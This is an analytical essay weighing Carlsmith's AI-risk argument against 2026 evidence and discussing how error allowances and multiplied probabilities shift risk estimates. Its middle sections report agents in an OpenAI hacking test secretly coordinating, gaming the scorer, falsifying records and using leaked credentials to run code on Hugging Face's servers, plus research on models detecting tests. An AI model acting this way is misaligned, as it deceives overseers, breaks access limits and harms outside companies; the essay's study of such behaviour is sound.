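Much of Carlsmith's argument is still about systems that nobody has built. His first premise requires systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The fourth and fifth premises, a trillion dollars of damage and permanent disempowerment, remain forecasts about stronger systems. The sixth is about what makes a future good, which no experiment could settle.

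There is now real-world evidence for the second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and his company released Opus 5.5 ten days later. Researchers can partly test the third premise by observing how existing systems behave when their goals differ from their developers' wishes. Several claims from before 2022 were about this kind of behavior.

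### Exploiting flaws in a stated goal

The paperclip story is about a machine that does what its owner literally asked for and ruins everything else he cares about. It illustrates the general claim that AI systems will exploit gaps between the goal people state and the result they want.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for other ways to pass. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and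 files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything.

The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any proof obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so their original cheat would have worked. One agent organised hundreds of others to find a way round the expected check. Some tried to swap the target for an easier one, and others tried to alter the records or interfere with the scoring. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, or about 50% by a looser definition. About 7% managed to falsify something, always on a small scale.

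This bears the claim out, but it doesn't show how often agents cheat. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and METR's data covers only agents that used the message board. METR had to rely on AI systems it calls "often-unreliable" to sort through about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says the report mentions every important redaction. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to invite investigators in the future affected some of its drafting decisions.

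By 2021 it was also a fairly safe prediction, because researchers had already seen simpler systems do similar things. DeepMind's spreadsheet of alignment failures includes many older cases.

### Taking access that nobody gave

Bostrom predicted in *Superintelligence* that AI systems would have reason to acquire resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a hypothetical paperclip-making AI that builds specialised machines to work out "ways of appropriating more resources from humans".

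On 10 July an ExploitGym agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with the other agents. By the next afternoon agents were running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents also used somebody else's rented cloud server and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

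The evidence supports this claim too. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. As the theory predicts, they sought access as a means to something else, mainly learning how the scorer worked. But they were all trying to pass the same test. Instrumental convergence is about agents with very different goals, and the incident can't show whether such agents would have behaved the same way.

Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Bostrom also expected AI systems to preserve themselves, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the group. This is weak evidence against him, because the agents' recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left. The agents also don't seem to have wanted the Hugging Face servers for their own sake, since their interest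 fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

Developers may be able to train this behaviour away. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) then reported that the model was much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside its given boundaries. The company had widened its tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It admits that the tests have limits, and they are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside testing.

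### Behaving differently in a test

The worry behind the counting argument was that a system with the wrong goals would behave well while people could still change it. To do that, the system has to recognise when people are testing it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six models can tell tests from ordinary use. The researchers gave each model prompts of both kinds, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell them apart. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that refused to assess one leading model's alignment. The model had so often said it was being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

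The classifier shows that the models contain information about testing, but not that they act on it. Test prompts may be worded differently from other prompts, and a model could register the wording without changing its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of awareness, adds that it could bias test results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks people are watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

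The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test and behaved badly anyway. They tried to disguise their actions based on what they believed about the scorer. But in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and they seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. This is quite different from hiding their goals until it was safe to act on them.

The claim is therefore partly supported. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and at least one evaluator thought the problem serious enough to withhold a judgement. Nobody has shown a system hiding its worst behaviour in tests and then showing it in real use, though such a system would be hard to catch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that risk is low through a series of eight claims, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes,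 so arguments for safety can also rest on a premise that is hard to check.

### Misunderstanding human values

Some early discussions suggested that machines would have great trouble grasping what people want. Garfinkel doubted this in 2018.

The July incident supports him. METR found that the agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Their main misunderstanding was about how the scorer worked.

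The evidence does not support this claim, at least for obvious cases such as whether to hack a company. Harder moral questions might still confuse AI systems, and the agents' written reasoning might leave out some of what influenced them.

How much this weakens an AI risk argument depends on whether the argument relied on the claim. Carlsmith's did not, because it concerns systems that understand the world well but pursue the wrong goals. The argument about deception even requires a system to have an accurate model of its trainers' goals, since otherwise it could not pretend to share them. An argument that catastrophe would follow from a machine misunderstanding human wishes is weakened more.

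### Speeding up AI development

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Nobody has built such a machine, but AI systems already help develop their successors, so people can measure how much they help.

Anthropic reported in the September system card that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic described the outside findings as consistent with its own conclusion. METR drafted the summary of its tests, and Anthropic could review and edit it.

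A longer investigation gave a higher figure. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to results from unreleased models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about double, but it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

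Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 in the pace of progress, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just under the doubling that Anthropic said it had not seen in September, so the two findings may be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

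The doubling is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may improve faster than other abilities. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned blog post, says the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. In quick polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

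Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

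But Good predicted more than a doubling. He expected each improvement to lead to further ones, faster and faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out under what conditions that would happen. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour or computing power.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computation to train a system of a given ability. Efficiency can feed back into research in two ways. Past discoveries may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. The model measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

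a + (b × c) > 1

where *a* is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new discoveries, *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capabilities.

Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The total is 0.7, so doubling efficiency makes discoveries arrive about 1.6 times as fast (2 to the power 0.7). But because efficiency is now twice as high, its percentage growth rate falls by about a fifth, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI became twice as useful for research, *b* would be 1.6 and the total 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 7%.

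From the data they had, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a self-sustaining acceleration needs research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. They roughly estimated that productivity had risen by 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and this rate seemed to be increasing. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be exaggerated. The researchers published these estimates in September, before METR's assessment, and do not rule out that the rate will reach 15% soon.

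So the evidence partly supports Good's claim. AI has probably made AI research substantially faster, but there is no good evidence that this speedup can sustain itself. His word "unquestionably" is hard to defend, because discoveries may become harder to make, and shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could interrupt it. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

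Some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What a confirmed prediction is worth

| Claim made before 2022 | Verdict | Stronger version that nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will exploit flaws in their stated goals | Borne out | They will do so in ways that people can't notice or reverse |
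| Systems will acquire access or resources nobody gave them | Borne out | Systems with very different goals will all seek power, even at great cost to people |
| Systems will behave differently when they believe they are being tested | Partly borne out | They will hide harmful goals until people can no longer stop them |
| Systems will misunderstand human values | Not borne out | They will misjudge hard moral questions when a great deal depends on the answer |
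| AI will speed up its own development sharply | Partly borne out | The acceleration will continue without more people or computers |

None of these claims included a date or a number. "Systems will acquire resources nobody gave them" would have fitted the attack on Hugging Face, but also an agent that used a few extra minutes of computing time. A prediction that would probably have come true even if the theory behind it were wrong is weak evidence for that theory. Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being right, and the theory makes an event 95% likely. If the event had an 80% chance of happening even if the theory were wrong, seeing it should raise their confidence in the theory only to 54%. If that chance was 30%, their confidence should rise to 76%.

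Cheating on tests is closer to the first case, because training rewards systems for passing tests, and one could expect some cheating without believing anything about power. It was much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack an outside company, and the older claims did not describe anything so specific. People looking back in 2026 are also more likely to remember old claims that still seem relevant than ones that researchers quietly dropped.

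Other evidence confirms part of an argument but does not test its last steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's help with research as proof that AI could improve itself reliably with little human direction. Evidence from the July incident is limited in the same way. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, how training had produced their behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Hugging Face cut the agents off by 13 July, and by then they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

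Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project chose evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown as a test. An attack on a company's servers is only a step towards that kind of evidence.

### Whether early success should reduce the allowance for later steps

If Carlsmith turns out to be right about his early premises, the probability that all his premises are true goes up, because fewer remain uncertain. People may also have reason to become more confident in his reasoning about the later premises, but that depends on whether the same thing would cause mistakes in both.

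Suppose an author is either careful, with a 5% chance of a mistake in each step, or careless, with a 40% chance. If the two are equally likely, the chance of a mistake in any given step is 22.5%. If three steps then turn out to be correct, the author is probably careful, and the chance of a mistake in the next step falls to about 12%.

But perhaps the three steps were so easy that even a careless author would have had only a 10% chance of a mistake in each. Getting them right is then weak evidence that the author is careful, and the allowance for a hard step falls only to about 21%. If mistakes in the later steps are unrelated to the author's general care, the allowance shouldn't fall at all.

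Carlsmith's early premises are mostly about technology and incentives. The superforecasters disagreed with him mainly about the later ones, which are about whether people could regain control after a disaster. Evidence about how well people detect and stop capable agents would do more to settle that disagreement than further evidence that companies will build such agents or that the agents sometimes break rules. The July incident provides a little evidence for each side. The agents coordinated for days and got into another company's servers, but they never got the general cheat they were seeking, and they lost their access to Hugging Face.

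## How the choice of error rate changes a risk estimate

The failure rates that people could borrow for AI risk arguments run from about 0.1%, for retractions, to about 51%, for failed replications. How much the choice matters depends on the gap between two risks: the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is unsound. Ord and colleagues multiply each risk by its own probability and add the results. Replacing P(A) with 1 − P(not A) gives the same total in a more convenient form:

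P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The correction added to an argument's risk estimate is the error allowance times the gap, which is the risk if the argument fails minus the argument's estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10%, and someone would put it at 1% if the argument failed. The gap is −9 percentage points, so an allowance of 50% gives a correction of −4.5 points and a risk of 5.5%.

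| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Total with a 0.1% allowance | Total with a 10% allowance | Total with a 50% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9.99% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 10.02% | 12% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 94.9% | 86% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |

The correction can't be larger than the allowance for error, because two probabilities can differ by at most 100 percentage points. An allowance the size of a retraction rate therefore moves any estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That is far larger than an estimate of one in a billion but negligible in a forecast of 10%. An allowance of 50% can nearly halve the 10% forecast, double it or leave it unchanged, depending on how high the risk is if the argument is unsound.

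Near-certain forecasts are much more sensitive to the choice of error rate. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, and a reader would put the risk at 5% without it. The reader's estimate stays above 90% only if the allowance for error is below about 10%, which is lower than most of the failure rates that SCORE measured. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the pessimism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that its authors spent years looking for solutions and found none. He thinks it would be a mistake for a non-expert to become equally pessimistic from reading the book alone. The authors might still expect catastrophe if one of the book's arguments failed, which would make their P(X|not A) high, while a new reader's may be low. But their years of work probably relied on many of the ideas in the book, so one mistaken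 idea could undermine both the book and that work.

### The risk that remains if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues thought P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, was generally even harder to estimate than the allowance. For the Large Hadron Collider, they said few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what it is. They instead worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

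To bring Carlsmith's 5% estimate below 1%, we would have to put the chance that his argument is unsound above 80%, even if we assumed there is no risk if it is unsound. In SCORE's strictest test of replication, 71% of findings failed. Someone who thinks the risk is under 1% therefore needs a specific objection to the argument, or a reason to think such arguments fail more often than social science findings do.

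P(X|not A) is hard to set, partly because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Carlsmith's argument would be unsound if his 40% for permanent disempowerment should have been 4%, which would lower his total to about 0.5%, or if it should have been 80%, which would raise his total to about 10%. P(X|not A) is an average over every way the argument could be wrong, weighted by how likely each one is, and nobody has a complete list.

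Averaging a small risk estimate over its possible errors can easily raise it. If 5% is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the corrected figures are 0.5% and 50%, and their average is about 25%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a similar example in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. Someone who starts at 1% might come to think there is a 90% chance that 1% is right, an 8% chance that the answer is 0% and a 2% chance that it is 30%. Their estimate should rise to 1.5%, although they think the lower alternative is four times as likely as the higher one. This increase depends on giving 30% a 2% chance, which some sceptics would say is too high.

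Other routes to catastrophe also remain. Carlsmith and Nate Soares, a co-author of the book, discussed cases outside Carlsmith's premises, such as developers releasing a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith added that people might fail to build safe systems even if doing so were easy. He didn't think such cases made up anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Harms is concerned about a wider set of dangers, including people using an obedient AI system to commit some horrific act, and humans gradually losing control under competitive pressure.

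Whether those dangers belong in P(X|not A) depends on what X is. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If these don't overlap, the total is 10.6%. Suppose his argument about misalignment has a 50% chance of being unsound, and misaligned AI poses no risk if the argument is unsound. The estimate then falls from 10.6% to 9.3% if X means any such catastrophe, and from 2.6% to 1.3% if X means a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

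Reference classes could also provide a value for P(X|not A), but their estimates vary widely. Freitas-Groff's classes averaged about 4% by one method and 0.03% by another. With a 50% allowance for error, Carlsmith's 5% estimate would fall to 4.5% using the first average and 2.5% using the second.

### Counting the same doubt twice

An estimate that assigns a probability to each premise already allows for false premises. Carlsmith's 5% is the chance that all six of his premises are true, which leaves a 95% chance that at least one is false, so he already agrees with a reader who objects that one of them is probably false. The error allowance should cover only mistakes in the estimate itself. He may have misjudged a probability, or the argument's structure may be wrong, for instance because it omits a route to catastrophe or uses a word in two senses.

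Suppose a reader hears a good objection to the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. The reader could halve the premise's probability from 40% to 20%, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.6%. Keeping the 40% but giving the whole argument a 50% chance of being unsound, and assuming no risk if it is, also gives 2.6%. Doing both gives 1.3%, but it counts the same objection twice.

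General doubts about a forecast are harder to keep separate from the estimates of its premises. Carlsmith tried to include his suspicion of such forecasts in his probabilities, but he didn't say how much it lowered them, so readers who share the suspicion can't replace his reduction with their own. They could instead estimate the premises afresh, ignoring general doubts, and then adjust the result once for those doubts.

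The same doubt can also affect P(X|not A), the estimate of the risk without Carlsmith's argument. The median from a survey of AI experts would be a convenient figure to use, but many of the experts will have read his argument or a similar one. If the argument is unsound, their median may be wrong for the same reason. A better figure would come from people who had considered AI but not his argument, though they would be hard to identify.

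### Reasons to think the estimate is too low

The correction can raise or lower an estimate, depending on whether unsound arguments usually understate or overstate the risk. Soares and Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, think multiplying the premises' probabilities makes the risk look too small.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a middling probability. If every premise gets 50%, an argument with six premises gives about 1.6%, and one with three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions of his argument. Soares noticed that this was close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and worried that the estimate mostly reflected the method.

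The method had much less effect on Soares's own numbers. He gave the three-premise version 77%, and his quick estimate using all six premises came to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the same error, but eight points is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, which was mostly about the premises. Soares expected advanced AI sooner, thought it would be harder to make safe, and doubted that a trillion-dollar disaster would come first as a warning.

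Soares also thinks that people underestimate how much the premises depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control in general. If it is, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each premise alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance that all three are true. The correct answer is about 36%, because the premises tend to be true together. Someone who correctly conditioned each premise on the earlier ones would give the first 50%, the second 82% and the third 89%. Few people would be comfortable assigning such high probabilities to claims about the distant future, even after imagining that the earlier premises had come true.

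Lifland's reason is that one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A reader who imagines one typical developer will probably estimate a much lower risk. Having many developers raises the risk less if other developers' safe systems could contain the dangerous one.

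Carlsmith accepted part of this. He told Soares that he had been thinking about raising the probability of his fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be more likely to lose control altogether. That may help explain why he later doubled his estimate, though he never said so. But he thought some claims really do require several things to happen, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to judge that prediction. He thought a claim should be divided into as many parts as it really has, with any shared cause made a premise of its own, and that AI catastrophe needed about three parts.

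Soares's comments also include a chain that leads to the opposite conclusion. In this chain, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same cautious habit now produces a forecast of probable doom. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. If humanity would certainly survive with all three and would have a 40% chance otherwise, its chance of survival rises to about 54%.

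Harms makes a similar point against Bentham's Bulldog, who reached his 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, a cautious-sounding 99% chance of surviving each year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog didn't adjust the later stages enough, although Bentham's Bulldog says that each probability assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Choosing reasonable-looking numbers can therefore make the estimated risk too high or too low, depending on whether the multiplied probabilities are for steps toward safety or toward disaster.

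Adding up the chances of separate routes to an outcome can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, describes how slightly overestimating each of many routes can produce a large overestimate in total. If ten routes each have a 2% chance and someone gives each of them 5%, the total is 50% when it should be 20%. TFD rarely sees anyone do the sum. More often, people say there are many ways for something to happen and leave readers with the impression that it is likely.

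### What the record of multiplying shows

The best-known failure of multiplying probabilities is Nate Silver's 2% estimate of Trump's chance of winning the nomination. He raised it to about 5% a month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes his later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". But events with a 2% chance happen about once in every 50 such forecasts, so one miss is weak evidence against the method, especially since few people would remember the forecast if Trump had lost.

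Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) gives an ordinary case where the method works. Businesses often estimate how many people will become customers by estimating the share who get through each step, and Kaufman says these estimates do pretty well, much better than a single guess. He admits that it is hard to imagine that the early steps have succeeded and to adjust one's other beliefs enough. His first estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

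A business can easily correct a bad guess by comparing its estimate for each step with what past customers did. Carlsmith's later premises have no such record. Success with customers shows that multiplying estimates works when the estimates are good, which neither side disputes.

People may also make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Tim van Gelder, 2016) describes an alleged tendency not to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, but a story made of such steps can easily sound likely. Readers who accept an AI risk story because each part seems plausible may be making this mistake, and writing out the probabilities would help them.

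### Reasons to think the estimate is too high

Critics who think the estimates are too high, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, argue that people who already worry about AI are more likely to produce them. Where such a group gives a premise 40%, a more typical group might give it 10%. In Carlsmith's chain, that change alone would lower the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

Bentham's Bulldog adds two reasons not to defer to people with high estimates. He thinks that anyone who had deferred in this way about other existential risks would have a poor record, and that the people most worried about AI often hold unusual views on other subjects too. He still says that an estimate near 30% isn't totally insane.

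Selection effects are a better reason to distrust a consensus than a particular premise, since a premise can be true even if everyone who accepts it was easy to persuade. Carlsmith had already tried to correct for the influence of the people around him, so a reader who lowers his 5% risk estimate for the same reason may be counting that doubt twice.

Both biases could be real, because selection affects the probabilities people give to the premises and multiplying affects how those probabilities combine. If multiplying halves an estimate and selection doubles it, the two cancel, and 5% is right even though the reasoning behind it contains two mistakes.

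Even when the direction of an error is unknown, allowing for it can raise a low estimate much more than lower it. Carlsmith suggested to Soares a simpler argument for AI risk, based on the probability of advanced AI by 2070 and the probability that the most worried researchers are right about it. Suppose someone estimates the risk at 5%, then gives a 5% chance that Soares's 77% is right. Their estimate rises to 8.6%. If they instead give a 5% chance to a sceptic's estimate of 0.1%, it falls only to about 4.8%. A sceptic could object that this gives the most influence to whoever names the highest number. Whether the objection holds depends on whether Soares's reasons, examined one by one, deserve even a 5% chance of being right.
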